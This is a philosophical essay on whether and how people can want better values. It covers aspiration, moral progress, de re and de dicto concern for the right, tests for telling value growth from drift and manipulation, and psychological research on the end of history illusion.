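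They are probably right that Jane's reasons are less unusual than Callard suggests. But all three agree that people can sensibly work towards a value they do not yet fully understand, which is all that the wish for better values requires. However, a recruit to a sect could also say that he admires its members and senses something important in their life that he cannot yet put into words.

Callard answers that a person aspires only if what they are moving towards really is good. She thought otherwise at first, but while writing her book she tried to describe somebody who aspires to become a gangster, and each time the story worked just as well as one about ambition, in which a person pursues on a larger scale something they already want. Her answer settles how to use the word "aspiration", but it doesn't help the recruit find out beforehand whether he is aspiring or ambitious.

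### Wanting to be more generous

People's current values often give them a reason to want those values revised. Suppose a woman admires generous people and is ashamed that she keeps count of what her friends owe her. She already values generosity, which involves caring about other people's needs and giving gladly, and she can see that she does neither as much as she should. Valuing generosity therefore gives her a reason to care about some things more than she does now, and she would fail to live up to that value if all her concerns stayed exactly as they are.

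Callard calls this *self-cultivation* and distinguishes it from aspiration, because the person can see in advance what she will gain. Callard's example comes from her visits to relatives in Hungary, who served meat at every meal. She was a vegetarian, and she decided that she was failing to be a good guest by refusing the food. She thought a good guest enjoys what her hosts offer, so she set out to change her tastes as well as her behaviour.

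This is the easiest argument for a cautious person to accept, but it can only recommend changes that serve an ideal the person already has. Bad ideals work in the same way. A man who wants to be tough has a reason of this kind to get rid of his pity. Even Callard's example could trouble someone who thinks that animals matter, since she let hospitality override her reluctance to eat them. (A person may also have the more open-ended ideal of doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be.)

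### Whether progress is only apparent

Everyone who wants better values assumes that new values can be better and not just different. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier, 2022) discusses the philosopher Jesse Prinz's objection that people judge their past values by their present ones, which always seem better "for the trivial reason that we embrace our present values". Parfit's landowner thinks that he grew out of socialism. If he had grown into it instead, he would have thought that an improvement too. If people see progress whatever values they end up with, their seeing it is no evidence that their values improved.

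Even aimless change can look like progress in hindsight. Suppose someone's values wander like the earlier walker, who took a hundred random steps along a line and typically ended up about ten steps from the start. Their values after fifty steps will typically be about seven steps from their current ones, and their values after seventy-five steps about five. Judged by their current values, they will seem to have been getting steadily closer to the right ones.

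Williams's argument survives this objection, at least for a realist. Romans and modern Europeans contradict each other about slavery, so at least one side is badly wrong. If the modern Europeans are wrong, they have the sort of blind spot he suspects. But the objection does cast doubt on the hope that further change will tend to correct such mistakes.

People can recognise some mistakes without relying on the later values. Williams mentions people who supported genocide because they believed Jews were conspiring to overthrow civilisation. Anyone can find out that this is false, whatever their moral outlook. Prinz himself accepts tests of this kind, including consistency and agreement with the facts, although he holds that moral judgements are true only relative to people's emotional dispositions. So this reply to the objection does not require moral realism. But it is a limited reply, because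 a cruel man can be consistent and well informed, and people who hope to become better usually hope for more than consistency.

How a change came about also matters. A man who stops defending slavery after reading what former slaves wrote about their lives has learned something about slavery, while one who starts defending it after inheriting a plantation may have learned only that it now serves his interests. Someone who rejects realism can still prefer the first change if they already want their values to depend on what they know about the people affected.

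Wider sympathy is harder to defend in this way. Singer argued that any rational being can come to see that their own interests are no more important than the similar interests of others. Michael Huemer replies that caring only about one's own tribe is not illogical, so the claim that tribes don't matter is itself a moral judgement. Huemer seems right. A man whose sympathies have narrowed can say that he has outgrown sentimentality, and an anti-realist can answer him only from values the man may not share. Singer later accepted moral realism.

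Agreement between people who started far apart is better evidence. If their values moved at random, they would tend to end up farther apart. Many societies have moved towards liberal values over a long period, and Huemer argues that the best explanation is that they are getting closer to the moral truth. But trade, conquest, imitation and the dispositions all humans inherited from common ancestors could also make societies more alike. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached it separately and against their own interests. For an anti-realist, it can answer part of Mill's worry by showing that a value does not depend on whether someone was born in London or Peking, but it cannot show that the value is correct in any further sense.

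Philip Kitcher tries to do without that further sense. In his view, people invented morality to deal with failures of altruism that disrupted life in their groups, and moral progress means doing this better. Moral truth is then what the rules would settle into once nobody could improve them further. This gives an anti-realist a way to call one code better than another. But Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that his account fixes the purpose of morality in advance, although people can revise what they think morality is for. The account has trouble explaining, for instance, why starting to care about animals would be progress, since that need not make human groups more harmonious.

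## Caring about what is right, and caring about particular things

People can want to become better without having a theory of moral progress. A woman may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and expect to learn more about it. Or she may care about certain people and things and give little thought to morality as such. Most decent people probably do some of both, but the two motives give them different reasons for accepting or rejecting a proposed change to their values.

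### Wanting a sloop

Philosophers mark the difference with two Latin phrases, *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, borrows an example from W. V. Quine. A woman says that she wants a sloop, a sailing boat with one mast. On the de re reading, she wants a particular boat, perhaps one she has seen in the harbour. On the de dicto reading, she wants some sloop or other. Suppose she learns that the boat in the harbour is not a sloop. She will probably still want it if she wanted that particular boat, but she will look elsewhere if she was going to buy it only because she wanted a sloop.

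"Kalista desires to do what is right" has the same two readings. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, takes this sentence from the philosopher James Dreier. If Kalista has a *de re concern for the right*, she cares directly about the things that make acts right, such as a friend's welfare. She sits with a sick friend because she wants him to feel less alone. If she has a *de dicto concern for the right*, she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. She could want this with no idea, or a terrible idea, of what is right. Carbonell points out that if Kalista thought it right to beat up homeless people, this concern would make her want to do it.

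### Smith's argument

Michael Smith used the distinction in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to argue about how moral judgements motivate people. He imagines a man who has always voted for a libertarian party and gets into an argument with a friend. The friend persuades him that the values he hoped the libertarians would promote are themselves mistaken. He now judges that he should vote for the social democrats, and if he is a good and strong-willed person, he comes to want to. Smith's argument goes roughly like this:

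1. The motives of good and strong-willed people reliably follow their moral judgements, even when the judgements change.
2. Suppose that people can judge an act right without wanting to do it, and without being irrational. Then something besides the judgement must explain why good people's motives follow.
3. The voter's de re concerns cannot explain it, because he wanted to vote for the libertarians and nothing in that desire would turn him against them.
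4. A standing desire to do what is right, de dicto, could explain it. Once he judges that voting for the social democrats is right, this desire gives him a motive to do so.
5. But then he cares about justice, honesty and even his own children only as ways of doing what is right. Good people care about such things directly, and Smith calls the derived kind of caring "a fetish or moral vice".
6. So the supposition in step 2 is false. Anyone who judges an act right will have some motive to do it, unless weakness of will or some other irrationality gets in the way.

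Philosophers call Smith's conclusion *internalism* and the view he rejects *externalism*.

Smith's fifth step relies on an example from Bernard Williams. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to favour their wives in such cases, Williams thinks he has had "one thought too many".

Smith wanted to refute externalism, but his fifth step also raises a problem for wanting better values. A person who wants her values corrected, whatever their flaws turn out to be, seems to have the motive that Smith calls a fetish.

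### Whether the motive is a fetish

Lillehammer points out that nobody in the drowning example changes his mind. The example shows at most that a man who already loves his wife should not need a general desire to do right in order to save her. Someone who has just changed his fundamental values is in a different position. Suppose a man has always believed that morality requires little of him, and then comes to think he must sacrifice everything he has. If at first he acts only because he wants to do right, people might forgive him for not yet wanting the sacrifice itself.

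Lillehammer also describes a woman who is tired of her husband and meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but at that moment she does not care about his feelings. Her standing desire to do what is right keeps her faithful. Similarly, a father who learns that his son is a murderer may tell the police, knowing that his son will go to the gas chamber. It would be strange to demand that a good father directly want to send his son there.

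Carbonell thinks that the man who must sacrifice everything needs no forgiveness. Suppose he has devoted much of his life to painting watercolours. He is attached to his art through years of habit, skill and feeling, and if he could stop caring about it the moment he lost an argument, one might doubt that he had ever been committed to it. So it can be good for de re concerns to change slowly, and a de dicto concern lets him act on his new judgement in the meantime. Carbonell thinks a de dicto concern is also useful when de re concerns conflict, and when a person does not yet know what is right. A voter who cannot tell whether a higher minimum wage would help the poor may still care a lot about voting the right way, and so try to find out.

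Dreier tries to explain the voter's change without relying on a desire that Smith could call a fetish. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* (Zhang 2021) explains that Dreier starts from ends that people can reach only by acquiring other ends. Someone who wants a rewarding career must come to care about something in particular, such as relieving patients' pain. Dreier suggests that ordinary moral people similarly desire to desire what they judge to be right. When David comes to judge that researchers should stop using chimpanzees in medical experiments, this second-order desire produces a direct desire that they stop. The new desire is then independent of the second-order one, so David wants the experiments to end, and not merely on the condition that ending them is right.

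Zhang objects that the second-order desire makes a person's various moral desires more coherent, so on Smith's own account of rationality every rational person would have it. Judgement and motive would then be necessarily connected, which would make Dreier an internalist. This matters to the dispute with Smith, but less to someone thinking about her own values. Wherever it comes from, Dreier's second-order desire is a progressive meta-preference. But the concerns it produces may resist later correction. If David changes his mind about the experiments, his concern for the chimpanzees may well persist, because it no longer depends on his judgement.

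Many of Smith's critics say that good people can have both kinds of concern. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, replies that the de dicto concern is a fetish even then. Following R. Jay Wallace, Zhang takes a fetish to be an interest in something that does not merit it. A man in love with his shoes has a fetish even if he also loves his friends. Zhang argues that rightness does not merit a good person's interest either, because a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right. If a stranger needs help, his need makes it right to help him. The rightness of helping cannot be part of what makes it right, so it is not a further reason to help.

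Even if Zhang is correct about this, people who do not know what is right still have a use for the de dicto concern. Carbonell compares one view of rightness to a blood test. A "positive" result tells the doctor that certain antibodies are present, and gives her no reason for treatment beyond the antibodies themselves. But a patient who does not know whether she has the antibodies has every reason to want the result and to act on it. (Carbonell herself suspects that rightness is more than a signal, since it also reflects how much each consideration ought to count, as a final grade reflects how much a teacher thinks each essay should count.)

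Many supporters of Smith's charge use it against the view, which goes back to Kant, that people deserve moral praise when they do what is right because it is right. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that a de re account of moral praise has recently supplanted this view, but distinguishes four things the charge might mean and argues that none of them defeats the older view. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, compares morality with health. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and trusts doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Few people would call this a vice, and a direct devotion to spirulina would seem odder. Haley can also adapt if her health changes what she should eat. Leafy vegetables are good for most people, but doctors warn patients who take the drug warfarin against those rich in vitamin K, so Haley would stop eating them if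 she took it.

The comparison with health is imperfect, because nobody minds if Haley eats kale only because it is healthy, but her husband might well mind if she were kind to him only because it was right. Bosco's other example avoids this difficulty. Sean becomes convinced that he should vote for the social democrats, and his wish to do right outweighs the financial benefit he would get from the libertarians. It would be perverse to count that against him. Smith's complaint seems fair against a person who has no direct concern for anyone, but it does not show that good people would be better off without any de dicto concern.

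### Why people re-examine their deepest beliefs

Aboodi (2013) argues in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?* that good people need the de dicto concern, not just that it is excusable. A moral belief is *underived* if the person who holds it does not base it entirely on other moral principles. Someone who believes in human rights only because they promote happiness can reevaluate that belief by checking whether they do. If her belief has no further moral ground, she can't check it this way, but she may still have reason to reconsider it, for example because a person she respects disagrees or because she discovers that she acquired the belief in an unreliable way.

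Aboodi asks what would motivate her to do so. Smith's good people care directly about things like justice and equality, but a desire to promote equality doesn't give anyone a motive to ask whether equality is worth promoting, while a desire to do what is right, whatever that is, does.

One rival explanation is that people re-examine one value because it gets in the way of another. Isabel wants to keep her promises and to reduce suffering, and she finds that breaking a promise would prevent a great deal of suffering. She might decide that promises do not matter in such cases. But if she decides this only because it lets her prevent the suffering, she has not examined the value of promises. Aboodi compares her to someone who decides that promises do not bind people who would have to get up early to keep them. To examine the question properly, Isabel has to care about the true answer.

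Aboodi argues that curiosity about moral truth is not enough, because it does not explain which moral questions good people think about and when. If Smith's voter has come to doubt his libertarian principles, he ought to reconsider them before the election. It would be irresponsible to spend that time wondering whether states can own land on the moon, however interesting he found the question. A person who examines her beliefs in order to act on the answer will consider the urgent questions first.

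This seems right for the reflective good person Aboodi has in mind, though she need not believe in a moral truth independent of her attitudes. She might re-examine her commitment to equality because she wants to act on whatever best fits everything else she cares about. That is still a de dicto concern, because she does not know in advance what it will require, but it is a cautious one, because she keeps her other values in place while she judges the one in doubt.

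Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, reports a related weakness that Paulina Sliwa sees in purely de re concerns. Fairness usually makes an act right, but a fair division of disputed land could have catastrophic effects. Someone moved only by fairness would divide the land anyway, so when she does act rightly, it is partly by luck.

In *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, Aboodi argues that the de dicto motive can be the less virtuous one when it is better to act directly from an attachment, such as love for one's spouse, or when the de dicto motive has practical disadvantages. Both circumstances apply to the husband in Williams's example, who need not stop to consider whether saving his wife is right, since he loves her and she is drowning.

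### One mother and two persuaders

Marta, a hypothetical mother, has two young children and a stepson, Leo, whom she feeds and clothes but otherwise ignores. Her sister tells her that she is wronging Leo and should learn to care about him. A preacher she has started listening to says that a mother's special love for her own children is a form of selfishness, and he offers a retreat where she can rid herself of it.

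Suppose first that Marta has only a de re concern for her own children's welfare. She has an excellent reason to refuse the preacher, because her children will fare worse if she stops loving them. Like Gandhi when he refuses the pill, she can reason this way without finding the flaw in the preacher's argument. But she also has little reason to listen to her sister. Time spent on Leo is mostly time taken from the other two, and her love for them gives her no reason to think that he matters.

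Now suppose she has only a de dicto concern for the right. She knows that sincere people have often been badly wrong, so she takes her sister seriously. If her sister convinces her, she will start helping Leo with his homework before she feels much for him, and the feeling may follow. But she has the same reason to take the preacher seriously. If he convinces her, she will go on his retreat and work hard at it, and the more conscientious she is, the worse it will be for her children. Haley is vulnerable in the same way, because anyone who can pass for a good dietitian can change what she eats.

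So de re concern tends to favour keeping one's values, and de dicto concern tends to favour revising them. Both tendencies have exceptions. Lillehammer's woman at the party stays faithful because of her de dicto concern when her affection lapses, and a month later she may be glad she did. Parfit's nobleman might still have given the peasants the land after he stopped caring about them, if he had kept a de dicto concern and still judged that he should. De re concern protects Marta's love only while she has that love. If it fades through exhaustion or a long separation, de re concern will no longer give her any reason to want it back.

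De re concern also doesn't protect her beliefs about means. The preacher could persuade her, without changing her love for her children, that they will flourish only at his boarding school. The openness she needs to avoid such mistakes can come from love. A mother who wants whatever is good for her daughter has a de re concern as far as morality goes, but she may have no fixed idea of what is good for the girl. She can learn that it includes more freedom than she had planned to allow, without being open to correction about whether her daughter matters.

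### Having both motives

Carbonell says that the two motives complement each other, and that a moral saint would both care directly about the people she helps and help them because it is right. Marta could have both as well. Some simple numbers show how they might combine. Suppose that doing what is right is worth 10 to her, whatever it turns out to be, and that keeping a particular attachment as it is now is worth a further *W*. Let *c* be her confidence that she ought to give it up. Giving it up is worth 10*c* to her, and keeping it is worth 10(1 − *c*) + *W*. So she gives it up only if

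*c* > 1/2 + *W*/20.

If Marta's love for her children is worth 6, she has to be more than 80% confident that the preacher is right before she goes along. Her sister asks her to give up much less, only the habit of keeping all her time for her own two children. If that habit is worth 1, the threshold falls to 55%. So Marta demands better evidence from the preacher than from her sister, without knowing in advance which of them is right. She would refuse them both if she had no de dicto concern, and would go along with either as soon as her confidence passed 50% if she had no de re concern.

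This is an advantage of having both motives, but it has limits. The stronger an attachment is, the more evidence a person needs before giving it up, whether or not the attachment is good. A planter who loves his way of life will want to be very sure before he admits that he should free his slaves. The preacher can also succeed by weakening Marta's love first. Suppose she is 70% confident that he is right, which is not enough to make her give up her love. He persuades her to come to the retreat to see what it is like, and after a month away from her children her love is worth only 2 to her. The threshold is now 60%, so she gives up the rest of her love without having heard any new arguments.

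The conflict between keeping and revising her values therefore remains, but it is now a conflict within Marta about how much each motive should count. She cannot settle it by consulting either motive. Her love for her children favours a high value for *W*, while her wish to do right favours whatever value is right, and the preacher has views about which value that is.

Howard describes a third motive that might seem to avoid the split. Jules craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. Only Big Kahuna burgers have both, so he wants Big Kahuna burgers, although he has no particular burger in mind and does not think of them by that name. Similarly, a person might be drawn to right acts by the very features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. She would have no conflict between loving her children and doing what is right, but she would already have to be sensitive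 to those features. If Marta's sympathies leave out Leo, she lacks this motive and needs some other reason to seek it.

She might hope that careful reflection would eventually lead everyone to the same weights. Smith argued in 1994 that people who reasoned ideally would converge in what they desired for its own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he concludes that his argument for this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and do their best to make their own beliefs and desires coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up believing that morality rests on a different kind of principle. One would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them reasoned from credible premises. Smith now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Unless that or something like it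 succeeds, Marta and her sister could both reflect as well as anyone can and still disagree about how much she owes Leo.

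## Telling growth from drift and manipulation

If people could tell good changes in their values from bad ones, they could satisfy both wishes by accepting the good changes and guarding against the rest. There are four obvious things to ask about a change: whether the person would have approved of it beforehand, whether they approve of it now, how it came about, and whether the new values are in fact better. The answers often disagree, even in cases as simple as these:

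- Anna, Ammann's vegetarian, gave up meat because of a friend's argument about animal suffering. She first spent months reading about farms and looking for a flaw in the argument.
- Colin signed up for a weekend course on stress that turned out to belong to a cult. The group kept him short of sleep and away from his friends, and praised or shamed him for what he said. Two years later he is devoted to its leader.
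- Ruth used to volunteer at a food bank and give away a tenth of her pay. Then she took a job in a rich city, where she hardly ever met anyone poor. Nobody argued with her about poverty, but over ten years she stopped caring about it.
- Jane, Callard's music student, finished her class and came to love music.

### Approval beforehand

Before the course, Colin would have been horrified to learn what he would become, and the younger Ruth would have been ashamed of the older one. A rule that allows only changes a person endorses in advance would have protected them both, but it would also block changes whose worth people can see only afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who prefers to stay childless because it leaves him time for his friends and money for the causes he supports. He knows from talking to parents that if he adopted a child, he would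 come to prefer life with that child. The rule would forbid him to adopt, however good his life as a parent would be.

Jane passes, because she wanted to love music before she knew what there was to love in it. With Anna, it depends on whether one asks about how her values would change or where they would end up. As a meat-eater, she might well have agreed to change her mind if given a good argument, but she would have said no if asked whether she wanted to end up refusing her mother's roast.

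### Approval afterwards

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test for *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would later judge themselves better off as a result. This works well enough when the nudge changes only how people pursue their goals. A diner who hopes for a long life may pick the salad because the menu lists it first, and later be glad that it did.

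Suppose that a government nudges Pettigrew's childless man into adopting. He will be glad too, but only because the nudge changed what he wanted, so his gladness hardly seems enough to justify it. Colin is also glad, and tells visitors that the group saved his life. If we judge changes in values by retrospective endorsement, we have to approve of indoctrination whenever it works.

Later approval is weak evidence even when nobody has manipulated anyone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which, after choosing between two options, people came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So people may approve of a choice partly because they made it. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that for life-changing decisions the test may not give a single answer, since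 people might be happy whichever way they chose.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman showed that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason for doing something. In Pettigrew's version of her example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, while if she waits three months there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love the child she has and would not exchange that child for any other. But this is a bad reason to conceive now.

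One could require approval at both times, which would rule out what happened to Colin and Ruth. Pettigrew thinks that this still lets through too much. He imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. If he has a child, he will value everything less, and put the two lives at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood before and after, so the change passes both tests, but he gives up a life he would have valued at 120 for one he values at 12. (One might object that the numbers come from two different selves and may not share a scale.)

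Thaler and Sunstein's test is also more demanding than simply asking Colin, because it concerns what a person would say with unlimited time, all the evidence and no irrational habits of thought. A rested and well-informed Colin might disown the cult. But Pettigrew points out that somebody has to decide which habits count as irrational, and theorists disagree about this even for pensions, where they dispute how much less a person may care about their distant future than about the present. If the tester removes Colin's habit of trusting the leader, the tester has already taken a side on whether that trust is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

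### Sour grapes

People can come to approve of a bad situation without anyone persuading them to. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called this an *adaptive preference*, meaning one that has shifted to fit what the person can get. He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't wrong him, since he doesn't want them. But Elster argues that the fox thinks they are sour because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. And if preferences adapted without limit, every possible arrangement would satisfy them.

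Ruth's change may be partly of this kind. In her new life she had no food bank to go to and no friends who wanted to discuss poverty, so it was easier to stop caring than to care and do nothing.

A Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have also fits her desires to her circumstances, but Elster sees nothing wrong with this "character planning". Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, asks how this differs from the fox's change. The difference can't just be that the fox changed unconsciously, because hunger and tiredness also produce unplanned preferences. Nor can it be that the Stoic's meta-preferences were in charge. In an example Colburn borrows from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman has been brought up to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her meta-preference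 favours obedience, but it would be odd to say that she governs herself better by suppressing her reluctance.

Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*, meaning that the person necessarily does not know the true explanation of the preference. The fox could not go on calling the grapes sour if he saw that he did so only because they were out of reach. The Stoic, by contrast, knows why she has few desires and is content with that.

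This suggests a practical check: telling people why they have a preference and seeing whether they keep it. Ruth might be embarrassed to hear that she lost interest in poverty because caring about it had become socially awkward. But the check would miss some bad influences. Colin's leader may openly tell recruits that he breaks people down to rebuild them, and some will thank him for it.

### How the change came about

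Process tests look at the causes of a change instead of asking for the person's verdict on it. In their usual form, they require that the person changed for reasons, with adequate information and without pressure, and could have resisted. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an influential version by John Christman. On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

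1. They did not resist the development of the desire when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Their lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Anna meets all three conditions. Colin fails the second, because he was too tired and isolated to reflect. Ruth paid no attention to what was happening to her, so the question is whether she would have resisted if she had. She surely would have in her first year in the city, but by the sixth she might not have minded. The conditions do not specify which year's reaction counts. As with Gandhi's small pills, each year she may find the next year's change acceptable.

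Ammann also judges a change by its process, and calls it *legitimate* or *illegitimate* without asking whether the new values are good. Legitimacy depends on how far the person determined the process, and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann compares two people who both come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively, free to give up at any time. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same new value, so only the process can explain why the second case is disturbing. Ammann finds a third case mixed, in which someone comes to love jazz through videos that a recommendation system keeps showing them. Nobody coerced this viewer, but they did not set out to learn anything and may have found it hard to stop watching. In *Value Malleability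 and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

A process can fail these tests even if nobody has done anything wrong. *Manipulation* is influence on someone's values that bypasses their judgement, as the cult's influence on Colin did. Ruth's values drifted without anyone manipulating her, so a rule against manipulation would not have helped her.

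Upbringing is a harder case for process tests. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desires through habit. Parents do this long before a child can weigh reasons or refuse, so if a value is legitimate only when it came through reasons, nobody's first values are legitimate. Christman's first condition allows an adult to ask whether she would have resisted if she had paid attention to how her values were being formed, but she will answer with the values her parents gave her.

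Philosophers also disagree about whether a good process is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the view that people must remain independent of others' authority, however freely they gave that independence up. On this view, a critic could object to Colin's life even if he had joined after a year of calm study. The same objection would apply to a nun who took her vows in the same way, so the test would rule out certain ways of life no matter how people chose them.

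### Whether the new values are better

A content test directly assesses whether the person's new values are an improvement. Anna passes if the suffering of animals matters morally, and Ruth fails if poor strangers matter as much as she used to think.

The test assumes a standard that does not depend on the values the person holds. Judging Anna's change by her old values would turn the test into prospective endorsement, and judging it by her new ones would turn it into retrospective endorsement. Moral realists think that there is such a standard, and Kitcher tries to find one in what morality is for. *Moral Progress* (Eriksen, Sauer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the different criteria that philosophers have used.

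Even with an agreed standard, a content test alone would permit too much. Someone who secretly drugged the water supply could defend it by pointing out that everybody had become kinder. Colin's leader is also sure that he gives people better values.

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes to the other extreme when she writes about whole societies. Sauer explains in *Trust the Process* that she locates progress in how a social change happens, not in what the change is. The book chapter *What Is Moral Progress?* takes a position in between, holding that an improvement is moral progress in the fullest sense only if it involves better moral capacities or comes about through their use. If murders in a town fell because most of its young men had emigrated, the town would be better off, but its people would not have made moral progress.

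### Path and destination

The four cases come out as follows.

| Case | Would approve beforehand | Approves afterwards | Good process | Better values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, convinced by an argument | Yes to the path, no to the destination | Yes | Yes | Yes, if animal suffering matters |
| Colin, recruited by a cult | No | Yes | No | No, unless the leader deserves his devotion |
| Ruth, who stopped caring about poverty | No | Yes, she thinks she was naive | Doubtful, as there was no pressure but also no reason | No, if poor strangers still matter |
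| Jane, who came to love music | Yes, in outline | Yes | Yes | Yes, if loving music is worthwhile |

Everyone approves afterwards, so that test can't separate the cases at all. Most people will find Anna, Jane and Colin easy to judge, because for each of them the path and the destination are both good or both bad. (Someone who thinks that animals don't matter will find Anna harder.)

The hard cases are those where a good process produces bad values or a bad process produces good ones. Suppose Colin had been a racist and the cult used the same methods to rid him of his racism. Hardly anyone would want him to have it back, but he could still complain about what the cult did to him. He could also examine the case against racism now and keep his new attitude for those reasons. The attitude would then have a better foundation than it had at first, provided the cult left him able to think for himself.

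The opposite case is a doctor in the 1920s who read the respected journals, debated with colleagues, came under no particular pressure, and concluded that the state should sterilise people it considered unfit. He may largely pass a process test, although his conclusion was terrible. Reasoning well from the evidence and opinions available at the time makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. This supports Ammann's emphasis on being able to turn back, since the doctor may be wrong for twenty years before anyone around him notices.

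Ruth's case is difficult for another reason. Her new values look bad, at least to anyone who shares her old ones, but it isn't clear that the way she came to hold them was bad enough to object to. People move house, change jobs and make new friends all the time, and they could not live normally if they had to justify every effect these changes had on what they cared about.

### Better informed or just different

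People's preferences often change because they learn facts, discover what they enjoy or think harder about what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these changes from others. An AI assistant could then aim at what the person would want if better informed, which might seem to avoid some of the problems above. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, does not count it as distortion when users adjust their values because a factual error was corrected.

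But values can also change through drift, through choice (as when people practise an art to appreciate it more), or through transformation (which might include becoming a parent). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this *genuine value change*, and say the new preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the old. They raise the same problem about preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Even with more information, the assistant would not know whether to serve the person's old values or the new ones.

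Ruth clearly drifted. Anna mostly became better informed, although nothing she read about farms could by itself show that the suffering of pigs counts. Jane chose to change, but she also seems better informed, because she can now follow a melody that she used to miss as it passes from one instrument to another. Colin will say that he, too, perceives things that outsiders miss, but anyone with the score can check what Jane hears. The score can't show that she ought to care about what she hears, though, and on that point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right.

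### Standards that can change too

Process tests seem the most useful of the four, because people who disagree about which values someone should end up with can often agree that nobody should acquire them through exhaustion and lies. But wanting one's values to change only through reasons is itself a preference about how one's preferences form. Franklin and colleagues call this a *preference-change preference*, and people have different ones.

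Colin's group taught him that private doubt is vanity and that obedience clears the mind. By those standards, his own path was excellent and Anna's months of looking for flaws were stubbornness. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the regress that follows. If manipulation can distort a person's desires, it can also distort their approval of those desires, so that approval needs checking, and so does each further approval. Philosophers usually respond by requiring the reflection to meet certain conditions, such as being free of distortion. Someone still has to decide what counts as distortion, and Colin and Anna would decide differently.

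Anna's standards could also change through a process she approves of. She might read a careful argument that people who follow long chains of moral reasoning go wrong more often than people who trust the habits they grew up with. If she found no flaw in it after several months, her respect for arguments would require her to start trusting them less.

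## What people expect and want of their own future values

Parfit's nobleman signed his document because he expected his socialism to fade. Most people seem to expect to change less than he did, and mostly for the better. Psychologists have tested how accurate these expectations are and asked people which parts of themselves they would like to change.

Most of the studies on values use a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People rate how important ten basic values, such as security and achievement, are as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Concern for others is opposite status and success, and openness to change is opposite tradition and security.

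### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, gave this questionnaire to 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone rated their present values. Some, the *reporters*, then answered as they would have ten years earlier, while the others, the *predictors*, answered as they thought they would in ten years' time. The researchers measured how far each person's two sets of ratings differed, regardless of direction. They then compared predictors with reporters ten years older, such as 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life.

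The predictors expected less change than the reporters remembered. The gap was wider for values than for personality, which the researchers tested on another 7,519 people. The standardised coefficient was −0.46 for values and −0.14 for personality, where 0 would mean no difference between predictors and reporters. The gap in values narrowed with age but was still −0.34 among the oldest participants. Quoidbach and his co-authors concluded that people of all ages believe they have recently become the person they will remain, and called this the *end of history illusion*.

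They also argued that the illusion costs people money. In a study of 170 adults, one group said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years. The other would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago. Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the second group knew things the first could not, such as whether the band's later albums were good.

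Jarrett's main complaint is that the researchers never followed anyone over time, so people who reported past changes may have exaggerated them. For personality, the researchers could partly answer this with an American study that had tested the same people about ten years apart. The agreement between those two tests was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In the French sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little, although the two studies used different questionnaires. The researchers had no such check for values.

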